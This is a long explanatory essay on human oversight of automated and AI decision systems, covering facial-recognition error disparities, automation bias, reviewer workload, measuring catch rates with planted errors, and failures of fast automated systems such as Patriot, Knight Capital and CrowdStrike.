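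The task is hard because the software has searched a huge collection for lookalikes, so even the wrong candidates closely resemble the person in the photograph. An officer who is good at telling ordinary strangers apart may still struggle with such a list. The error rates also include missed matches, so they don't show how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Police officers may do better or worse with a different system.

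### What review does to unequal errors

Even if officers catch most wrong matches, the algorithm can give them far more to catch for Black people than for White people. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, at a threshold of 0.80, the old police algorithm had a false positive rate of 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for White people. In 1,000 searches per group for people who are not in the database, that gives 55 searches with a wrong candidate for Black people and 0.4 for White people.

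If *f* is the false positive rate and *c* is the catch rate, the number of wrong results that get past the reviewers in 1,000 searches is:

1,000 × f × (1 − c)

The assumed catch rates in the table, 80% in the second row and 60% in the third, are only illustrative.

| Wrong results per 1,000 searches | Black people | White people | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 55 | 0.4 | 54.6 | about 138 |
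| Reviewers catch 80% in both groups | 11 | 0.08 | 10.9 | about 138 |
| Reviewers catch 60% for Black people and 80% for White people | 22 | 0.08 | 21.9 | 275 |

If reviewers catch the same share of errors in both groups, they spare 44 Black people in every 1,000 searches from further police attention, or more if some searches return several wrong faces. That is a large benefit, but the ratio between the groups stays the same because review cuts both groups' errors to a fifth. The exact ratio is uncertain because the figure for White people rests on so few errors, but equal catch rates would leave any starting ratio unchanged.

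To equalise the results, the reviewers would have to catch about 99.85% of the wrong results for Black people while still catching 80% of those for White people. Reviewers did not come close to this in any experiment described here.

Reviewers may also catch mistakes at different rates for different groups. People are often worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they have had little contact with, so a mostly White team of officers could widen the gap between groups. Officers who knew about the algorithm's bias and took extra care could narrow it. A deployer can find out which happens only by recording reviewers' decisions separately for each group.

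### Why people accept wrong outputs

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who sees a suggested rating before examining a mammogram may adjust that rating slightly instead of forming an independent opinion. Anchoring would help explain why the clinicians did worse on some knee scans with a wrong AI diagnosis than with none. Low-confidence diagnoses also misled them, although they knew these were unreliable.

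Reviewers can also miss a machine's mistakes because they are trying to save effort. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on biased hiring advice, describes how people can use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of checking carefully. They may then follow wrong advice (a commission error), as when an officer stops a person because of a false match, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error).

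In the knee experiment, the average time clinicians spent per scan fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds with AI advice. For clinicians without specialist training it fell from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds, while the experts were already quick and their time hardly changed. The AI also misled the non-specialists about three times as often as the experts. The non-specialists' accuracy still rose from 79% to 95.5%, so working faster wasn't necessarily careless, but they may have saved time by skipping checks that would have exposed the AI's mistakes. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions.

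Attention also fades when errors are rare. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes how a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and its operator had stopped supervising it. The car alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

Most experiments contain too many AI errors to measure this loss of vigilance well. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms, 25% of the difficult questions and 9% of the knee readings. By contrast, about one in 208 of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 was wrong. An officer who handled two alerts per deployment would see a false one about once every 100 deployments. Officers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the laboratory participants did, though they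 also have information the participants lacked, such as the person's own explanation.

Fear of blame can push reviewers toward either accepting or overruling a machine's output. If an officer dismisses a correct alert and a wanted person escapes, the log records that the officer overruled the machine. If the officer accepts a false alert, some of the blame falls on the software. A recruiter who expects trouble for disagreeing with the AI also has a good reason to accept its recommendation. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

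Yet Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammogram study, argues in *AI bias may impair accuracy*, an article from the radiology society RSNA, that people are less prone to automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions. Both points can be true, since the effect of accountability probably depends on whether the employer holds reviewers responsible for the quality of their decisions or only for the times they disagree with the machine.

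### When a person and a machine do better together

A person and a machine often do worse together than the better of the two would alone. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found this on average, but not when it looked only at studies from 2022–23. Working together tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. The team usually did better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI, but the person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

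A reviewer therefore needs knowledge that the machine lacks. In an earlier experiment on difficult questions, people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the data and found that some participants probably knew facts the model lacked. Those participants could do well without being good at spotting the model's mistakes, by answering the questions they knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest. This advantage in knowledge shrinks as models learn more.

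The knee experiment fits the same explanation. The AI was more accurate than the average clinician but analysed only the scans. The clinicians also had each patient's medical history and physical examination results, so they could sometimes tell that a diagnosis made no sense for that patient. By contrast, the Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its models and its professionals the same information about each applicant. The professionals had no extra facts to correct the AI with, only their own opinions of what the facts meant.

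Even a useful machine can do harm in some cases. The clinicians did worse with the AI's advice than without it when its prediction for a knee scan was uncertain. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* used simulations to test the effect of withholding a machine's weakest predictions. This helped when the person was more accurate than the machine, but showing all the predictions worked better when the machine was more accurate.

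### Green's case against relying on reviewers

If reviewers often miss mistakes, a law requiring human review may reassure the public more than it protects them. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies from around the world. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green argues that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that nobody has properly tested this assumption. Most of the evidence, in Green's view, suggests that people can't oversee algorithms reliably.

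The second part of the argument is that officials can approve a flawed algorithm they might otherwise have rejected, because they assume that a person checking its results will catch its mistakes. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who failed to intervene.

Some of these features appear in the Home Office's defence of the police face search, which is that trained officers carefully review the results. Their review would not remove the disparity critics complained about unless the officers were much better at catching wrong matches for Black people.

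Green would keep human oversight and still allow some algorithms, but would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then be able to examine that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had passed a democratic review.

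Under this rule, the police chiefs who restored the lower threshold in 2024 would first have had to publish its error rates for each group and show how many wrong matches officers caught. They might still have won approval by arguing that the extra leads were worth it, but the people most likely to be falsely matched could have objected beforehand instead of learning about the bias more than a year later.

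Institutional approval can fail too. A review board may accept weak evidence, or a majority may approve a system whose errors fall mainly on a minority. The evidence can also become outdated when the supplier changes the model. The proposal covers only governments, so it would not affect a shop that bans customers based on a face match.

The strongest reply to Green's argument is that without a reviewer, nobody would notice the unusual case, such as a correct match to a man whose warrant a court has withdrawn. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that full automation may not be best when people have information the AI lacks. Researchers at HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, similarly consider human judgement indispensable in ambiguous lending cases. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act,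 adds that fairness includes accountability and empathy as well as freedom from bias. A claimant whose form is late may reasonably want to explain the reason to someone who can understand it.

This is a good argument against removing people from these decisions, but it is compatible with most of Green's proposal, because an agency could keep its reviewers and still have to prove that they are effective. It also shows that some of the evidence a review board would rely on has a weakness, because an experiment that gives the person and the machine the same facts will miss much of what a well-informed reviewer can contribute. An agency could run a fairer test by including some unusual cases, such as matches based on withdrawn warrants, and counting how many its reviewers notice with their normal records and workload.

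## Giving reviewers the authority, time and information to disagree

An agency that keeps its reviewers has to decide what they may do, how many cases they get and what appears on their screens. In May 2026 the EDPS turned these choices into a checklist for EU institutions. It is a tool for self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance, and it groups its boxes by theme. A deployer starting from nothing could work through them in this order:

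1. Define what the reviewer may change.
2. Protect reviewers who override or halt the system.
3. Limit the workload.
4. Choose what the screen shows, and when.
5. Train reviewers on the system's known failures.
6. Require a second reviewer for serious decisions.
7. Measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

The steps are in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. A clear screen is little use to a reviewer who has 30 seconds per case, and training is wasted on a reviewer whose manager forbids overrides.

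### Authority on paper and in the office

The EDPS wants the reviewer's task description to state that they may override the system. It should also list what else they may do, because a choice between "accept" and "reject" is often too narrow. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look like fraud. A person would quickly recognise the typing error, but that only helps if they can correct the record. In another example, a manager sees that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to change the entry.

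Formal authority can also fail because staff are afraid to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category but rarely did. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The Dutch Data Protection Authority adds that the advisers' handbook warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer reportedly told staff that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to explain themselves.

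Recording overrides is still necessary, and the EDPS recommends analysing all of them. The problem in Poland was that reviewers had to explain only their disagreements. A deployer could also ask for written reasons for acceptances, but at one minute each, 3,000 acceptances would take 50 hours. Asking for reasons for a random tenth would take five hours and still make it less convenient to agree by default.

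The Dutch authority wants organisations to assess the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes. One workable rule would be to protect reviewers from punishment for any override they can justify from the file, even if it later proves wrong, and to retrain those who repeatedly miss plain errors. People who halt the whole system need the same protection, so the deployer has to accept that some halts will prove unnecessary.

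### How many people careful review takes

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and "cool-down" periods after demanding decisions. It gives no figures, and the Dutch authority thinks no single review time suits every context. The deployer therefore has to measure how long careful review takes, for instance by timing experienced staff on a sample of cases before launch.

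Suppose the answer is six minutes and the system raises 3,000 alerts a day:

3,000 alerts × 6 minutes = 18,000 minutes = 300 hours

300 hours ÷ 6 productive hours per person = 50 people

All 50 reviewers have to be at work each day. If alerts arrive every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, the office needs to employ about 83. The table shows what happens with fewer.

| Reviewers on duty | Time per alert if they review everything | Alerts they can review at six minutes each |
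|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 minutes | 3,000 (100%) |
| 25 | 3 minutes | 1,500 (50%) |
| 5 | 36 seconds | 300 (10%) |

Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 150 words in 36 seconds, with no time left to think or look anything up. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. That left them even less time, just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI handled badly.

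An office with five reviewers can hire more, slow the system down or raise the alert threshold, which means fewer alerts but more misses. It can also review only some of the cases, but in Britain the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), requires meaningful human involvement in every decision, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough. If the decisions have significant effects on people, the 2,700 that nobody reviewed would count as solely automated, and the office would have to provide the safeguards required for such decisions.

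Outsiders such as journalists and regulators can make the same calculation. If they know the number of alerts, the number of reviewers and the length of a shift, they can often tell, without seeing any files, that careful review is impossible.

### Judging the case before seeing the machine's answer

A deployer can limit anchoring by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's output. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think before accepting an output. The main drawback is that reviewers have to do the whole task unaided, so the machine saves little time.

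The evidence for these methods is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simple explanations. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the three methods also made participants less likely to follow correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing methods did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations in a later study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective methods are often the ones people find most frustrating.

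Having reviewers make their own judgement first doesn't remove anchoring either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from a tissue image, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final one. The final estimate weighted their own figure at 0.55 and the AI's at 0.44, so someone who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI figure of 60% would tend to move almost halfway towards it. This happened whether the AI's figure was better or worse than their own. The AI's influence appeared stronger under time pressure, so a deployer can't make up for too few staff by asking reviewers to judge first.

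A randomised trial of diagnosis, *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second and 75% without it. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians in this trial gained by listening to it. The scores do not show which order is better when the AI is wrong, which matters more for oversight.

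A small analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people are less likely to defer to an AI when they are confident in their first answer. When 27 participants disagreed with an AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident. Confidence in a first judgement may therefore protect reviewers against bad advice, but also make them resist good advice when they are wrong.

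I would not impose this method on every case given these results.

Doing this on a random 5% of cases, or 150 of the 3,000 daily alerts, would take much less time and still show how often the machine changes reviewers' minds, and in which direction. The EDPS also recommends periodically testing reviewers without the system, which would show whether they are losing the skill to judge cases alone.

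### Confidence scores, explanations and colours

The EDPS wants screens to display a confidence score with each output. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of support and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Asking them reflective questions about its suggestions also helped, but they could follow visual aids uncritically. A score is only useful if it is accurate, so the deployer should check that outputs marked "90% confident" are right about nine times in ten, ideally for each group separately. Even then, as with the knee scans, people sometimes follow an answer they know to be doubtful.

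*AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task independently. In a welfare office, a reviewer can check "the income on the form differs from the March tax record" by looking at both documents, but "address history contributed 31% to the score" gives them nothing to check. Explanations can also make decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which wrong recommendations with simple, easily read explanations made 220 clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants.

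One newer approach varies the explanation. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which AI-written analysis to show participants predicting incomes or reoffending. They followed wrong recommendations less often than participants who received other kinds of help.

Layout also affects reviewers' judgement. The Dutch authority warns that a red risk score can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and that sorting people alphabetically by town may lead to more investigations in Amsterdam than in Zoetermeer. It also suggests adding random cases that the system did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in the queue is suspicious. The people in these cases are scrutinised only because they were picked at random, so reviewers should check only records the office already holds.

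### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A system that sends people only its uncertain cases needs far fewer reviewers. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports figures equivalent to about 5,000 cases for software that classifies medical notes.

| | Cases | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | about 3,615 | about 564 |
| Sent for review | about 1,385 | about 861 |
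| All cases | about 5,000 | about 1,425 |

Reviewing 28% of the cases would be an efficient use of staff, because a person would see 60% of the errors. But if reviewers corrected three-quarters of those errors, about 780 of the original 1,425 would remain, mostly in cases that the software accepted and nobody reviewed. A deployer should therefore add a random sample of confident outputs to the review queue to measure how often they are wrong.

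People may also behave differently when they know the machine has declined to answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, using 259 American clinicians who made treatment decisions from case descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them. Where the AI tended to be wrong, the clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions.

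Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than clinicians without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition. Perhaps some still took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. For these patients, failing to treat may be more dangerous than treating unnecessarily.

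The researchers also gave the method an advantage by using the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a deployed system has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong. *READY or Not* (2026) argues for testing the human review as part of the system, because the share of cases sent to people does not show how they handle those cases.

### Training, rotation and second reviewers

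The EDPS recommends training exercises built around known failures. A face-search officer, for example, could practise on lookalikes that the software has wrongly matched before. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. An update can change which mistakes the software makes, so the deployer should revise the training with every update.

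Rotating staff between tasks is meant to stop them from approving cases out of habit, but the checklist cites no experiment on this. Moving people on before they become skilled could also lower the catch rate, since specialist examiners did much better than ordinary passport officers at checking faces. It would be safer to rotate reviewers only among kinds of cases in which they are already expert.

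For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS wants more than one person to judge the case independently. The second person can review the first one's decision, which is quicker and lets them concentrate on its reasoning. Alternatively, both can judge the case without seeing each other's answer. This avoids anchoring but produces more disagreements, so the deployer needs a tie-breaking procedure and someone senior to use it. If a tenth of the 3,000 alerts need a second full review, that adds 30 hours of work a day, which requires five more people.

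*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested what happens when AI replaces the first of two readers. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women's scans. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from the AI as one from a human. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, probably because it had raised more false alarms for them to correct.

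### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Deployers rarely test whether any of these measures works. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard in its field. In the only directly relevant study it found, ten expert reviewers judged fabricated threat reports genuine as often as authentic ones.

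A seeded error is a known mistake planted among real cases to test whether reviewers catch it. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage, then immediately showing the screener whether they spotted them. The Dutch authority recommends a similar exercise for automated decisions and compares it to mystery shopping.

Suppose an office plants 60 errors over a month and its reviewers catch 45. The catch rate is 75%, but another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different result. With *p* for the catch rate, *n* for the number of planted errors and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

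(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of roughly 63% to 84%. The office can be fairly confident that its reviewers miss at least one in seven errors of this kind, and they may miss more than one in three. If it planted 240 errors and they caught 180, the range would narrow to about 69% to 80%.

An override rate cannot provide this information. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so measuring either requires knowing whether the advice was correct. The two invented teams in the table have the same override rate.

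| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 60 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 0 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 67% | 11% |

In ordinary work nobody knows how many outputs are wrong, so the manager sees only the 2%. Planting errors gives the office cases in which it knows the output is wrong. The office should also include some unusual cases in which the system is known to be right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override it.

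Crude planted errors, such as a man's photograph matched to a woman's, will make reviewers look better in the test than they are. If the errors arrive all at once, reviewers will notice and become more careful than usual. Spread over a month's 60,000 or so alerts, 60 errors are only one in a thousand. The interval assumes that the 60 results are independent, which they are not if one tired reviewer handled most of them. Comparing groups requires even more cases. If reviewers caught 24 of 30 planted errors about White people and 21 of 30 about Black people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

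Planted cases must never affect a real person, so the software has to intercept the decision before anyone stops a shopper or suspends a payment. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. Telling staff in advance that tests will take place, but not when, and using the results to train staff before using them to discipline anyone should reduce that risk.

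### Signs of nominal review

An auditor who cannot plant errors can still look for warning signs in the system's records. Each of them can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions take less time than reading the file | The case was simple, or the reviewer had read the file earlier | Compare the log of opened files with the time of each decision |
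| Overrides are close to zero | The system is rarely wrong, or an earlier check removed its errors | Have independent experts judge a random sample |
| Many written reasons are identical | Staff use an approved template, or one rule decides many cases | Ask the reviewer to explain several decisions from the files |
| Reviewers open only the files with certain scores | The summary shows a fact that settles the case, such as a missing licence | Review a random sample of the unopened files in full |
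| The second reviewer always agrees | Most cases are easy and both reviewers are right | Hide the first verdict for a month and compare |
| Approvals come in bursts | Staff read several files first and enter the decisions together | Ask staff how they work, and check when they opened the files |

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises doubts about whether officers were exercising their own judgement, though officers who were doing so would also agree often if the recommendations were usually right. In 2019 the British regulator advised flagging reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision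 making* (2019).

Average review times can hide nominal review. A reviewer who spends 16 minutes on one case in three and one minute on each of the others averages six minutes, the time the office planned. An auditor should therefore look at the spread of review times, separately for high and low scores.

### When a system needs too much correction

A simple calculation supports the EDPS's view that a system needing frequent correction should not be used. If 20% of 3,000 daily outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 75% of the errors, 150 wrong decisions still get through each day. If 1% are wrong and reviewers catch the same share, seven or eight get through. In this example, improving the software would protect far more people than any plausible improvement in the reviewers.

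However, "frequent" needs a definition. Most bags that an airport scanner flags contain nothing dangerous, and officers open them because the scanner cannot tell for certain. This is a reasonable use of an imprecise machine, since a wrong flag delays the traveller by a few minutes. But when a fraud filter suspends someone's benefits until a reviewer checks the file, a wrong flag harms that person before anyone can correct it. The deployer should therefore count the people harmed as well as the corrections. In the earlier example of 100,000 passers-by, officers who dismissed three-quarters of the 100 false alerts would still stop 25 innocent people to find 18 wanted ones.

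The EDPS's rule could also discourage the overrides it relies on. If frequent corrections show that a system is unfit, a manager who wants to keep it has a reason to make corrections rare, as some Polish managers did for fear of scrutiny from above. The deployer can guard against this by setting, before launch, the error rate at which it will withdraw the system, and by having someone outside the manager's team measure that rate on a random sample of all outputs, including those the reviewers did not override.

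## Keeping control when the system acts faster than a person

Planted errors, second reviewers and better screens all depend on the system waiting for the reviewer. Network-defence software can block traffic or isolate a computer within milliseconds, and trading software can buy shares just as fast. A person needs several seconds to read an alert, and often minutes to judge it. Making the software wait for approval slows it to the person's speed, but if it doesn't wait, the approval comes after the action has already happened.

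People can still control such a system, but they have to make most of their decisions before it acts.

### How far an error spreads before someone stops it

Suppose security software mistakes a routine update for a virus and starts cutting computers off from an office network, 50 of them a second. An analyst needs 90 seconds to notice, recognise the mistake and halt the software:

50 computers a second × 90 seconds = 4,500 computers

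An analyst who reacted twice as fast would still be too late for 2,250 computers. But if the deployer has capped the software at 100 isolations an hour, it reaches the cap and stops after two seconds, having isolated only 100 computers.

The cap gives the analyst an hour to respond. If nobody responds overnight, the software can isolate another 100 computers every hour, or 800 in eight hours. Under a stricter cap, the software would have to stop at its limit until a person renewed the allowance.

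Caps also slow the response to a real attack. If a virus has infected 1,000 computers and the cap is 100, the software will isolate 100 and leave 900 connected until somebody raises the cap. The deployer has to set the cap without knowing whether the next emergency will be an attack or a false alarm. The deployer should also set separate caps for different equipment, because losing 100 hospital servers is much worse than losing 100 laptops.

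### Controls that can replace approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends classifying actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they would do if wrong. Fixed rules then block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The table lists the main controls a deployer can use when a person cannot approve each action.

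| Control | Example | What it protects against | What human judgement is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set beforehand | At most 100 isolations an hour | A mistake that repeats quickly | Nobody weighs the individual case, even in an emergency the limit did not anticipate |
| Staged rollout | Update 1% of computers, check them, then update the rest | A faulty update that reaches everyone at once | Staff judge the first group and assume the others will behave the same way |
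| Reversible action | Quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it | Permanent loss | The action takes effect before anyone asks whether it is justified |
| Automatic halt | Stop if 20 computers crash within a minute | Damage that continues while staff look for the cause | Nobody considers whether stopping is more dangerous than continuing |
| Delay before an irreversible step | Hold a deletion for an hour | Hasty and permanent mistakes | None if someone checks during the hour, but all of it if silence counts as consent |
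| Sampling afterwards | Check 100 of yesterday's 10,000 actions | Errors that nobody reports | The judgement comes too late for the cases in the sample |

Undoing an action in software does not always undo its effects on people. A hospital may be able to reconnect its records system with one click, but patients will still have missed the operations it cancelled while the system was disconnected.

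Random samples of actions can easily miss rare errors, so reviewers should check a larger share of the actions that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

The next three cases come from official inquiries and, for CrowdStrike, from the company's own investigation. All three systems were highly automated, but none of the failures began with a mistake by a machine-learning model.

### Patriot, 2003: a minute to decide

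Patriot is an American air defence system that applies programmed criteria to radar tracks. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as a psychologist, much of that time for the US Army. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which attacks radars. The Tornado should have identified itself automatically, but its equipment had a fault the crew did not know about. The battery had no codes loaded for a second identification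 method. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of nearby air traffic.

The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The inquiry also criticised the programmed criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat. Narrower criteria, set beforehand, might have prevented the false alarm without requiring the soldiers to risk waiting.

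As a safeguard, commanders then left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made the launchers ready. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, an officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

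The standby setting was meant to give people a chance to check again, but the officer turned it off without realising that this amounted to an order to fire. A separate firing command would have helped, and so would a display that made the automatic mode obvious. Having more people involved did not help, because operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

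The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, identified a base-rate problem like the one in face searches. Patriot air-defence units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board estimated that the 60 deployed units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an error rate of one in a million could have produced several false alarms. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

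### Knight Capital, 2012: a limit that could not stop anything

Knight Capital was an American broker whose software split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The software included instructions that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The table follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

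| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages, but a technician misses one of eight servers and nobody checks the work |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 emails that mention the error before trading opens, and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts running the old code, which keeps sending orders after customers have received all their shares |
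| During the next 45 minutes or so | Staff look for the fault while the system keeps trading, and remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which makes the problem worse |

The software turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Senior staff noticed the unusual position when the market opened, so the main delay was in responding to it. Their monitoring screen did not display the trading limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

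Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked it to any control that could stop orders. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. If these positions grew at a steady rate over the 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately.

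The staged installation did not expose the mistake because the exchange programme that needed the new code began only on 1 August. Until then, nothing triggered the old instructions on the eighth server. The SEC concluded that a simple check by a second person could have revealed the missing installation. Returning to the earlier version also failed to fix the problem because the staff did not know that the old code was faulty. A deployer should test the process for returning to a previous version before it has to use it.

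The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market. The rule calls for preset financial limits that block orders before they go out. Article 14 of the EU AI Act focuses instead on whether a person can intervene, but human intervention would have given little protection at this speed.

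### CrowdStrike, 2024: one faulty file for everyone

CrowdStrike sells security software that uses AI models to detect attacks. But the fault that crashed its customers' computers on 19 July 2024 was in a separate set of detection rules, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company regularly sent out new rules so that the software could recognise new methods of attack.

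One of that day's rules used 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value in the 21st field. The automatic validator also missed it because it checked rules as if the software would supply all 21.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) dates the faulty file to 04:09 UTC and the corrected version to 05:27. In those 78 minutes, about 8.5 million computers received a file that crashed them, roughly 109,000 a minute on average. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a September 2024 hearing, describes grounded flights, cancelled surgery and disrupted emergency calls.

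CrowdStrike withdrew the file in 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of those that had crashed could not stay online long enough to download the correction. Customers needed days to recover. Staff initially had to repair the crashed computers by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows computers running the software to come back online.

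A staged rollout would have helped most. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited for crash reports, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Human approval would probably have helped much less, because the approver would have seen a file that had passed its automatic checks.

CrowdStrike now releases these rules in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out in a statement for the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had already introduced gradual releases and automatic rollback after a similar failure in 2007.

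### Why people approve what AI agents ask to do

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions. Some security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's network for attacks, now use these agents. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organisation receives about 100 security alerts a day and the largest nearly 1,000, though some reports give figures above 10,000 and there is no standard benchmark. A hundred alerts a day is one every 14 minutes on average, so many centres could have a person look at every alert, but not necessarily before an attack spreads.

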